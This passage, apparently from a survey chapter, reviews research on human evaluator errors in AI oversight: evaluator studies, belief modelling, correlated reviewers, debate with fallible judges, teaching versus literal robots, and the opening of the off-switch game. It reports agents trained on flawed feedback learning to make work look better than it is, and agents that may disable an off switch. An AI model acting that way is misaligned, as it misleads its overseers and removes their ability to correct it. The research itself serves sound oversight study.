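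An evaluator who values being right and chooses between two verdicts by softmax would be wrong at most half the time, so at least part of a 58.5% error rate is systematic. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, people accepted wrong outputs far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the increase. An error model fitted to these evaluators before training would have been badly wrong afterwards, although the evaluators hadn't changed.

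Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied evaluators who had time to investigate but already knew the model's answer. Their 106 participants each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question they stated a probability, read an answer by GPT-4, researched online for about 20 minutes and stated a final probability. Half of the participants received research guidance that GPT-4 had written for each question. Participants were right 73% of the time with the guidance and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

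GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted every answer without research would have done about as well as one who did research. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. They could therefore somewhat tell right answers from wrong ones, but not well enough to make research worthwhile.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people did best when they didn't converse with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and deferred on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of the others. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%, even though the person catches none of the model's errors.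 Once the model knows everything the person knows, this strategy does no better than always deferring. The experiments used non-experts, old models and simple kinds of help, so they don't rule out better procedures.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people oversee a coding agent on short Python tasks. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. People fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, with about twelve attempts at each. Confidence hardly varied, and people rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses with a rating.

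People did more than the minimum checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but they tested a risk specific to the task in only 40. These tests produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases. People recognised the evidence in 30 of those and fixed the defect in 26. Two more defects came to light in other ways. The largest drop, from 65 cases to 40, occurred when people chose what to check, so an error model based on how much they checked would predict poorly.

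The time people spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Recent experience may matter too. Straight after a visible failure, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects, but after one intervening task with correct code they fixed only 1 of 11, a figure that comes from six people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseers may also make more errors over a longer period, because extended use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. It is a position paper that relies largely on research into older kinds of automation, and direct evidence about agents is still limited.

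### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

A mistaken rating can still be informative if the learner knows what the evaluator thought they were rating. In a 2017 simulation, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators, watching on video, sometimes believed that the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball.

Suppose evaluators give 10 when the hand appears to grasp the ball and 0 when it visibly misses. A standard learner attributes the rating to what the hand actually did, so placing the hand in front of the ball, which looks like a grasp, scores 10. If real attempts to grasp succeed 80% of the time, they average only 8, so training favours placing the hand in front of the ball. A learner that is given the evaluators' beliefs attributes the 10 to grasping, so that placement scores 0 and a real attempt scores 8.

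In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for evaluators who see only part of what happened. They proved that standard training on such feedback can produce agents that make their work look better than it is, or that go to unnecessary lengths to impress the evaluator. Their remedy represents the evaluator's belief as a probability for each sequence of events that could have produced what the evaluator saw. An evaluator who is 90% sure that the hand is holding the ball gives a score of 9, and the learner takes that doubt into account. In small proof-of-concept experiments, modelling the evaluator's partial view improved the results.

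Real people don't hold a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Each feature has a true strength in what happened and a believed strength, called a feature belief, in what the evaluator thinks happened. The evaluator attaches a weight to each feature, positive if they like it and negative if they don't. Then

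true value = sum over features of (weight × true strength)

rating = sum over features of (weight × believed strength)

The learner has the ratings and both sets of strengths, but not the weights. It solves the second equation for the weights and substitutes them into the first. It can therefore recover the right value even from a misleading rating, such as one from a code reviewer who overlooks a security hole.

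Suppose the robot hand sometimes scratches the ball, and the usual camera doesn't show scratches. The evaluator sees three clips:

| What happened | Grasp: true | Grasp: believed | Scratch: true | Scratch: believed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean grasp | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Hand in front of the ball | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Grasp that scratches the ball | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

All three ratings imply that a grasp has a weight of 10. They contain no information about scratches, whose weight could be −6, 0 or +6, so a learner could conclude that the evaluator likes scratches. This uncertainty is the ambiguity, the set of differences between the true value function and others that would have produced the same feedback.

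If the evaluator also sees a close-up of a grasp with the scratch visible and gives it 4, the weight of a scratch must be −6. The learner can then correct the third clip's score from 10 to 4 without asking the evaluator to look again. A belief model is complete if it leaves no ambiguity. This is guaranteed when the true strengths in every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the believed strengths in the observations. Here, the true strengths in the third clip equal the believed strengths in the close-up.

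An evaluator can therefore misjudge many individual cases, but has to notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes. It could in principle be enough for one person in twelve to catch a flaw, if the learner knows who noticed it and everybody wants the same thing. If nobody ever notices a flaw, the learner can't tell whether people would mind it without other information about what they value.

Knowledge of symmetries is one such source. Lang and Forré describe a two-by-two grid containing a hand and a button. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so can't always tell where the hand and button are. If the learner lets mirror-image layouts have different values, a reward of +1 for pressing the button in one layout and −1 in the other cancels out in every rating, so the ratings can't rule it out. The evaluator presumably values mirror-image layouts equally, and assuming this removes the ambiguity,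 given that only pressing the button can earn a reward.

### What a belief model has to know

To use this method, the learner must know which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly each is present in any behaviour, and how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present. The main theory also assumes that the evaluator gives exact numerical ratings. If the evaluator compares behaviours instead, the learner can infer their values only up to a constant, which is harmless under some conditions but can distort the result under others.

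Modelling the evaluator's beliefs also doesn't remove the general problem that behaviour alone can't identify a goal. Lang and Forré point out that a model with a single feature called "goodness" can fit any evaluator. The feature's true strength is how good the behaviour is, and its believed strength is how good the evaluator thinks the behaviour is. But anyone who could write down the true strengths would already know what the evaluator wants. Belief modelling is useful only where beliefs are easier to find out than goals. This is plausible when the evaluator relies on a camera with a known blind spot, and much less so when a reviewer misunderstands a legal argument.

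Lang and Forré relax the requirement for an exact model with a property they call covering. A model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the true one allows. Suppose the evaluator thinks in terms of "damage", which includes scratches and dents, while the designer's model lists the two separately. The designer's model covers the evaluator's, because giving scratches and dents equal weights reproduces any attitude to damage. If a covering model is also complete, the learner can use it to infer the right values without knowing how the evaluator thinks.

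A more detailed model needs more varied feedback, though. If the evaluator notices scratches but never dents, a model with a single "damage" feature can learn from the scratches that dents are bad too, but a model with separate features for scratches and dents can't. The more detailed model's ambiguity is always at least as large as that of the model it covers.

Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model in practice by using a large AI model's internal representations as features. One version of the model would read the full record of what happened, and another would represent the evaluator's understanding. A simple set of weights would be fitted to the ratings using the second version's features, then applied to the first version's features to score behaviour. In the easiest case, where the evaluator only lacks some information, the same AI model can serve as both versions, provided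 that during fitting it sees only the video the evaluator saw.

If the evaluator sees everything but misunderstands it, the second version has to share the misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable copy from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and haven't tested any of it. The prompt may not work, since Liu and colleagues found that language models tend to overestimate how rational people are. An earlier copy would make mistakes, but not necessarily the ones people make.

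### Why more reviewers may not help

A designer who can't model an evaluator's errors may still be able to choose a procedure that tolerates them. The most familiar one is to ask several people and take a majority vote. If five reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, the probability that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

Now suppose the reviewers share a blind spot that makes them all wrong on the same 10% of cases. They err independently on one in nine of the remaining cases, so each reviewer's overall error rate is still 20%. Adding more reviewers can't bring the vote's error rate below 10%.

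| Number of reviewers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% |

Testing the reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference, because each is right 80% of the time in both columns. A designer would have to test them on the same cases and count how often they are wrong together. Two reviewers are both wrong on 4% of cases if their errors are independent, and on about 11% if they share the blind spot.

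Voting can even make evaluation worse on hard cases. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed the defect 75% of the time on one task and 8% on another. If five people with these success rates voted on whether the code had a defect, the majority would catch the first defect 90% of the time, but the second only 0.5%. Rejecting the code whenever anyone objects would catch the second defect 34% of the time, but it would also reject more good code. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of good code, five of them will block 41% of it.

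The same limit applies to automated or structured checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a procedure that accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is 30% and the checks fail independently, a false claim has about a 0.2% chance of passing five of them. But if all five overlook the same kind of flaw, adding more checks that also overlook it won't help.

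### Debate with a judge who is sometimes wrong

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, who may know much less than they do, decides which one wins. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one when each side can point out the other's weakest step.

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat consultancy when the debaters quote from a text the judge hasn't seen, but its advantage is smaller in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from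 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

Many experiments also make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, because they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In practice, a model chooses which answer to argue for, and is often right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges in which a procedure of this kind had beaten a frontier model that chose its own side.

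Theoretical work on debate usually allows for some error by the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) treats the judge as a source of random answers to questions about the disputed step. The analysis covers computations in which shifting the probability of each answer by at most δ shifts the probability of the final result by at most K × δ, where K is a constant. With K = 5, an error of 1 percentage point in the probability of every answer changes the probability of the result by at most 5 points.

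*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes this general kind of stability as a critical requirement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler procedure with stronger guarantees, but it works for exactly the same class of stable problems. Stability protects against small errors spread over many questions, but much less against a blind spot, where the judge may go from always right to always wrong on a few questions. In the example, such a change would make δ 100 points and the bound 500, which rules nothing out.

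Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, describes it as a fast way to evaluate a very large computation. In principle, people could answer every question in the computation, and debate saves work by examining only the disputed parts. But if people are systematically biased, the full computation may give an unsafe answer, and a perfect debate would only reach that answer faster.

In 2025 Irving proposed assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, challenges it. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever a marked question reaches the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

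This gives the challenger an advantage, which makes a win by Alice much more convincing. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so the judge is wrong on at most ten and Bob can overwrite ten. Bob could correct all the judge's mistakes, so if Alice wins whatever Bob does, she would also have won before a judge who made no mistakes. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

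The drawback is that Bob can also defeat true claims. If Alice's argument needs every one of its steps, Bob has to overwrite only one answer to defeat it. With ten overwrites, he can defeat ten arguments that have no questions in common, so Alice would need eleven. Some true claims have that much independent support, but a claim that rests on a long mathematical proof usually doesn't.

An extreme case is a debate over whether a particular computer program will ever stop. Questions about that program are a tiny fraction of questions about all programs, so if Bob knows the claim before choosing what to mark, he can mark every question relevant to it. Alice can then win only if she can prove the claim without the judge. Measuring ε over questions closely related to the claim would limit Bob more, but the designer would have to assume that the judge is reliable on that narrower set.

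The choice of distribution also matters for safety. A judge who is wrong on 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask is wrong on 10,000 in a million. Trained debaters might steer towards unusual questions, and all 5,000 questions in a debate could come from those 10,000. The judge would then be wrong throughout the debate despite meeting the 1% limit on ordinary questions. Designers can avoid this mismatch by recording the questions that debaters actually raise and measuring ε on those. But the distribution changes as the debaters learn, so an estimate of ε can go out of date.

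Estimating ε is difficult because many of the questions that matter have no known answer. Designers could have a team of experts, given much more time, check a random sample of the judge's answers. If the experts found no mistakes in 300 answers, the judge's error rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence, as long as the experts were right. The check would miss any errors that came from a blind spot the experts shared with the judge. Alternatively, designers could raise ε until debates stopped producing useful answers and then lower it slightly. This would show how much error the procedure can tolerate, which may be less than the judge makes.

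Bob also can't write out a list of marked questions when the number of possible questions is enormous. One solution is to save a copy of Bob at the start and ask it, when needed, whether it would mark a given question. The copy returns to its saved state after each answer, so it can't adapt its choices during the debate. The organisers can test it on random questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But the copy has to know in advance which questions will matter, which may be very hard in a long debate. Debaters with limited computing power can also account only for sets of errors that they can describe efficiently.

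### Evidence that fails together

Systematic error is a particular concern when AI agents do safety research and people judge the results. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is safe. They worry that the assessment could be confidently wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

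In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that a new agent has no hidden objective. Suppose the agent is initially equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each paper always gives a reassuring result if the agent is safe, and does so 30% of the time if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results lower the probability that the agent is unsafe to about 1 in 170,000.

Now suppose that all ten papers depend on the same theory of how such agents behave. If there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, and a wrong theory makes every result reassuring, the probability that the agent is unsafe falls only to about 4.8%. As with the reviewers' blind spot, more papers based on the same theory would hardly change this figure. The combined conclusion can be badly overconfident even if no paper contains a mistake of its own.

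According to Bowkis and colleagues, such correlations can arise when agents share weights and training data, when human reviewers share biases, or when whole lines of research rely on the same methods. Checking pairs of papers for overlap isn't enough, because a group can contain dependencies even when no two papers in it are correlated. Training can also make mistakes harder to find, because it rewards research that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Wen and colleagues' results support this last point, although they come from small models and short tasks.

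Human research has many of the same weaknesses, but most sciences correct their mistakes through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can rely less on this correction, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. They haven't tested their prediction that AI-written research will contain more undetected errors than human research.

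Debate doesn't yet solve this problem. It typically breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if each step is correct. But a safety assessment has to combine uncertain evidence, and a judge could assess each of the ten papers correctly and still give them far too much weight together. Limiting Bob to a fraction ε of the answers doesn't directly help either, since the mistake may be in how the answers are combined.

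Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that human reviewers could check more carefully. A second agent would test these results by trying to predict the original findings from them. With fewer pieces of evidence, reviewers would have fewer correlations to work out. An agent could instead select a few of the most important existing papers, but reviewers would then have to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

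## Why a model that predicts people well can misread them

The evaluators described so far made their mistakes unintentionally, but a person who knows that a machine is learning from them may deliberately pass over their best option because another choice would teach the machine more. For instance, a reviewer might reject a harmless command to teach the agent to be careful with a certain folder. An agent that assumes every choice aims at the best immediate result will misread this reviewer, while an agent that expects choices to be lessons will misread a reviewer who is only judging the command at hand.

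### A game in which only the human knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what they do and on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities by watching the human. The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the rules don't require either, because both get more reward when the robot knows θ.

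In one example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item was worth more, and would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the human makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, and a robot that expects the human to ignore it concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the pair is worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. One of each is the better choice whenever 51 exceeds both 92 × θ and 92 × (1 − θ), which holds for θ between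 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. So acting like an expert is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects an expert.

The robot benefits here without modelling the human as a teacher. If it did, it would infer from "one of each" that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55 rather than exactly 0.5, and would still make 50 of each.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same kind of benefit in simulations with 500 random reward functions on a grid. A simulated human who toured several areas of high reward taught the robot more than one who went straight to the best spot and stayed there, even though the robot's standard learning method assumed the human was not teaching. The robot did best when it assumed the human chose with moderate precision λ. If it assumed near-perfect choices, many goals implied the same path, so the human could not show the robot which goal was right.

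The best pair of policies in this game requires the human and the robot to agree on them beforehand. Real users and robots usually can't, so the robot has to guess whether the person is teaching.

### Literal and pedagogic models

Milli and Dragan define two kinds of human and two kinds of robot. A literal human chooses for the reward alone, and a literal robot assumes a literal human. A pedagogic human chooses what would inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot (many papers call it "pragmatic") assumes a pedagogic human. For a demonstration d and a goal r, with all goals equally likely at the start and ∝ meaning "is proportional to":

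literal human: P(d | r) ∝ exp(λ × reward of d under r)

literal robot: P(r | d) ∝ the literal human's P(d | r)

pedagogic human: P(d | r) ∝ the literal robot's P(r | d)

pedagogic robot: P(r | d) ∝ the pedagogic human's P(d | r)

The last two lines can be repeated for as many rounds as one likes, much as in level-k reasoning.

In the example of the pavement and the grass, the robot starts with even odds on whether it may walk on the grass. If there is no ban, a literal human walks on the grass half the time. A literal robot that sees the human on the pavement therefore raises the probability of a ban to 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 67%. If it sees the human on the grass, it knows there is no ban.

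When there is no ban, this robot would give "no ban" a probability of 1 after a walk on the grass and 1/3 after a walk on the pavement. A pedagogic human, who wants to teach the robot the truth, divides their choices in that ratio and so walks on the grass three times in four. After a walk on the pavement, a pedagogic robot then gives a ban a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80%. Further rounds of this reasoning give 86% and 89%, and slowly approach the result for a teacher who always walks on the grass when it is allowed.

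### Which mismatch is worse

Suppose the robot must then act on its conclusion. Acting correctly is worth 10 to both parties, acting wrongly is worth 0, and asking first is worth 7 because it takes time. After a walk on the pavement, a literal robot expects 6.7 from assuming a ban, so it asks. A pedagogic robot expects 8, so it assumes a ban without asking. The average payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
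|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 8.125 | 8.75 |
| Literal human | 7.75 | 7.5 |

Both robots do worse when they are wrong about the human than a correct robot would, but reading a literal human as a teacher gives the lowest payoff of all. Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game in which both parties have the same payoff. Write U(human, robot) for that payoff. The proof takes three steps:

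1. U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal), because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human.
2. U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because the pedagogic human adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal human does.
3. U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic), because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human.

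Steps 2 and 3 together show that a robot that reads a literal person as a teacher never does better than one that reads a teacher literally, and can do worse. This holds even if the person isn't rational, as long as their attempt to teach doesn't worsen the result with a robot that reads them literally.

But the ranking only compares two mismatches, so it doesn't determine which robot to build. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot gains 0.625 with each teacher and loses 0.25 with each literal human, so it is the better choice if more than 29% of people teach. The proof also assumes that each robot has an exact model of its own kind of human, but no robot has an exact model of real people.

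### A test with people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations from an experiment that Ho, Littman and colleagues reported in *Showing versus Doing*. Sixty people moved a figure across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe. Half of them just played for points. The other half also knew that someone would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive a bonus for that person's points.

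People in the teaching group visited more of the safe colours and went back over tiles they had already crossed, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 in the other group. A standard learning algorithm that assumed no teaching learned the rewards better from the teaching group's demonstrations than from the other group's.

In Milli and Dragan's analysis, each robot named the most probable of the eight reward functions. The pedagogic robot assumed that a teacher maximises

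points + κ × (increase in the literal robot's belief in the true rewards)

with softmax errors, where κ sets how much the teacher cares about teaching. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the people who were only playing than the literal robot did with the teachers. But the literal robot also did at least as well as the pedagogic robot with the teachers. Its small lead there could be due to chance, but the theory predicts a lead for the pedagogic robot. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did win, so the problem lay in how real teachers differ from the model.

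One difference is that not everybody in the teaching group taught. The literal model described 89.7% of the players better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the would-be teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which would still have put it ahead, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in unidentified ways that reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's. The model's settings may be part of the reason, because the researchers who built it chose them to produce paths that looked like people's.

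People who watch such demonstrations also benefit mainly from the teacher's effort. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed the same recordings to new participants and told some of them that the demonstrator was trying to teach. The odds of judging a colour correctly were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator really was teaching, but only 1.14 times as high when the observer had been told so. The instruction helped about equally whether the demonstrator was teaching or just playing. A perfect reasoner wouldn't gain from mistaking a player for a teacher, so the instruction may have just made observers more attentive.

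### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, but its inferences became no more accurate. In this model, each step comes from the pedagogic policy with probability α and from the literal policy otherwise. With α = 0.5, it predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model did.

They give a small example, with nine observations, of how this can happen. Put in terms of cooking, a cook wants either soup or a sandwich, and a robot sees which ingredient the cook picks. The soup cooks pick tomatoes twice and bread once. The sandwich cooks pick bread twice and meat four times. Two models give these probabilities:

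| | Tomatoes | Bread | Meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Sandwich, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Sandwich, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A model's prediction score is the product of the probabilities it gives to the nine picks. Model 1 scores (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ and model 2 scores (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, so the record is four times as probable under model 1. Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, and no model could predict these picks better.

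To score inference, multiply the probabilities that the robot gives to each cook's true goal, starting from even odds. Tomatoes always mean soup and meat always means a sandwich, so only the three bread picks matter. Under model 1, bread leaves the odds even, and the score is (1/2)³ = 1/8. Under model 2, bread means soup with probability 1/3 and a sandwich with probability 2/3. One of the three cooks wanted soup, so the score is (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, which is higher than 1/8. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3. That would give 8/81, which is lower than 1/8, but the tables give 2 and the claim holds.)

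This happens because the robot starts with even odds, although twice as many cooks want a sandwich. Model 2 overstates how often sandwich cooks pick bread, and this error happens to cancel the error in the starting odds. With the right starting odds, model 1 would also score 4/27. If both the model and the starting odds are exactly right, no other model can infer goals better on average.

A model can also predict people well but misread their goals when its starting odds are right, because much of what people do has nothing to do with their goals. Suppose soup and sandwiches are equally popular, cooks pick the ingredient that matches their goal 80% of the time, and everybody uses their right hand. One model assigns 100% probability to the right hand but 50% to each ingredient. Another assigns the correct probabilities to the ingredients but 50% to each hand. If eight out of ten picks match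 the goal, the first model gives the observed hands and ingredients about 150 times the probability that the second does. Yet a robot using the first model learns nothing about what anyone wants, while a robot using the second identifies the goal from a single pick 80% of the time.

A designer can avoid this problem by training for inference directly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to map behaviour straight to rewards, without a model of how people choose. The network came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark of simulated, biased walkers. The method needs examples of behaviour with known rewards, and it only works if users behave the way people did in the training data. If users notice that the machine is learning and start to teach it, the mapping no longer fits their behaviour. The method also doesn't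 predict what a person will do next, so it can't replace an error model for an agent that plays against people.

### When both sides reason about each other

The case for pedagogic robots rests on how much a team can gain when the human does teach. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a human and a robot cooking one of four recipes together, without the robot knowing which one. The table shows how often they made the right dish.

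| Human's precision λ | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human and robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No errors | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps a lot unless the human is very error-prone, in which case it helps little. In one simpler case, the robot initially expects salad, but the human wants soup and waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A literal robot learns too little from the wait, while a pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach.

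This comparison changes the human and the robot together, so it can't show which of them produces the gain. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varied them separately in a similar cooking game:

| | Pedagogic robot, expects no errors | Pedagogic robot, expects errors | Literal robot, expects no errors | Literal robot, expects errors |
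|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teacher, softmax errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal human, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal human, softmax errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Most of the gain comes from the human. A literal robot that expects no errors does as well with a teacher as a pedagogic robot does. With a literal human who makes no errors, the pedagogic robot scores 74% and the matching literal robot scores 70%. The ranking rules out that order for exact best responses, so the difference is presumably noise in the simulation.

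Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, who knew which robot was programmed to expect teaching. Across all the tasks, this pedagogic robot's advantage could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). The advantage was clear only in the hardest task, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 preferred the pedagogic robot, although many said they had behaved in much the same way with both.

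Pedagogic robots have another possible advantage, which average payoffs can hide. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply to Milli and Dragan that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to correct it. In their example, a human and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. Shape A needs a block at the side next. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot initially gives A a probability of b, and the human places a block at the side, a literal robot updates to

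b / (b + (1 − b) / 2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2 and the robot finishes B. Placing the block on top also leads to B, so a human who wants A can't get it, however precise the robot thinks they are. A pedagogic robot reasons that somebody who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so it takes a block at the side as a request for A.

This responsiveness is risky if people don't teach. Suppose b is 0.2 and people want A 20% of the time. The literal robot always builds B, so it is right 80% of the time with both teachers and literal humans. The pedagogic robot is always right with teachers but only 60% of the time with literal humans, because half of those who want B start at the side and it builds A for them. On average, the two robots do equally well if half the people teach. But a person who gets the wrong shape from the pedagogic robot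 can learn to start on top, while the literal robot will never build A, whatever a person does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in this kind of simulated task.

Teaching also requires a shared convention. Fisac and colleagues point out that a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", and either works if both parties expect it. People tend to settle on the obvious meaning, but a robot that works out an equilibrium on its own may settle on the other.

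### Do people and language models teach?

People change their behaviour when they know a machine is learning from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants who thought their choices would train an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this lost them money. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, the researchers' university, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the change persisted after they learned the training had ended.

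This isn't yet evidence of teaching. The researchers didn't ask about motives, and Kool suggests in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the setting may only have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Either way, a model fitted to ordinary play will mispredict people who are training a machine, and one fitted to training sessions may mispredict ordinary play.

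Language models increasingly act as teachers too. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models that watched a learner take a path through a network, then revealed one connection to help the learner find a better path. A model of an ideal teacher, who works out which connections the learner doesn't know about, best explained most of the language models' choices. A robot that learns from such teachers may therefore have more reason to interpret their choices as intended to teach. However, these teachers conveyed facts about the network rather than a goal, and the ideal-teacher model's better fit to their choices doesn't guarantee that it would support the best inferences.

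### Choosing a model for its task

To predict whether a reviewer will approve the next command, an agent should use whichever model best predicts approvals the model wasn't fitted to, whatever it implies about the reviewer's goals. To learn what the reviewer wants, the agent needs a model that has also been tested on known goals. Designers can give reviewers tasks with such goals, let the agent infer the goals from the reviewers' choices, and measure how well its resulting actions serve those goals.

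The test should include both reviewers who know that the agent is learning and reviewers who don't. It should also include reviewers who don't fit the agent's model, since the pedagogic robot seemed to work very well until it was tried with real teachers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) creates this mismatch in its benchmark for language-model assistants by giving the assistant a model of the user that deliberately differs from the simulated user.

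If designers don't know whether users will teach, a literal model is a sensible starting point, because it benefits from good teaching without relying on it. They should still check for cases like the two shapes, where a user who wants the less likely outcome has no way to get it. In those cases, letting the user state that preference directly may be safer than having the agent look for hidden lessons in everything the user does.

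## When a machine should let a person overrule it

An agent that has worked out what a person probably wants must still decide whether to act on its conclusion or give the person a chance to stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce this decision to a game with one possible action. The agent moves first and has three options. It can take the action without asking, which may mean disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off.

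An agent that is switched off can't achieve anything, so agents with almost any goal have a reason to keep running. The off-switch game shows when uncertainty about the goal gives an agent a stronger reason to leave the switch alone. In the game, the agent's action is worth U to the overseer, and switching off is worth 0. The agent's only aim is to benefit the overseer, so the two have the same payoff, but only the overseer knows U.

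### The value of waiting

Let π(U) be the probability that the overseer allows an action of value U. This function is the error model. If E stands for the average over the agent's beliefs about U, the three options are worth:

act: E[U]

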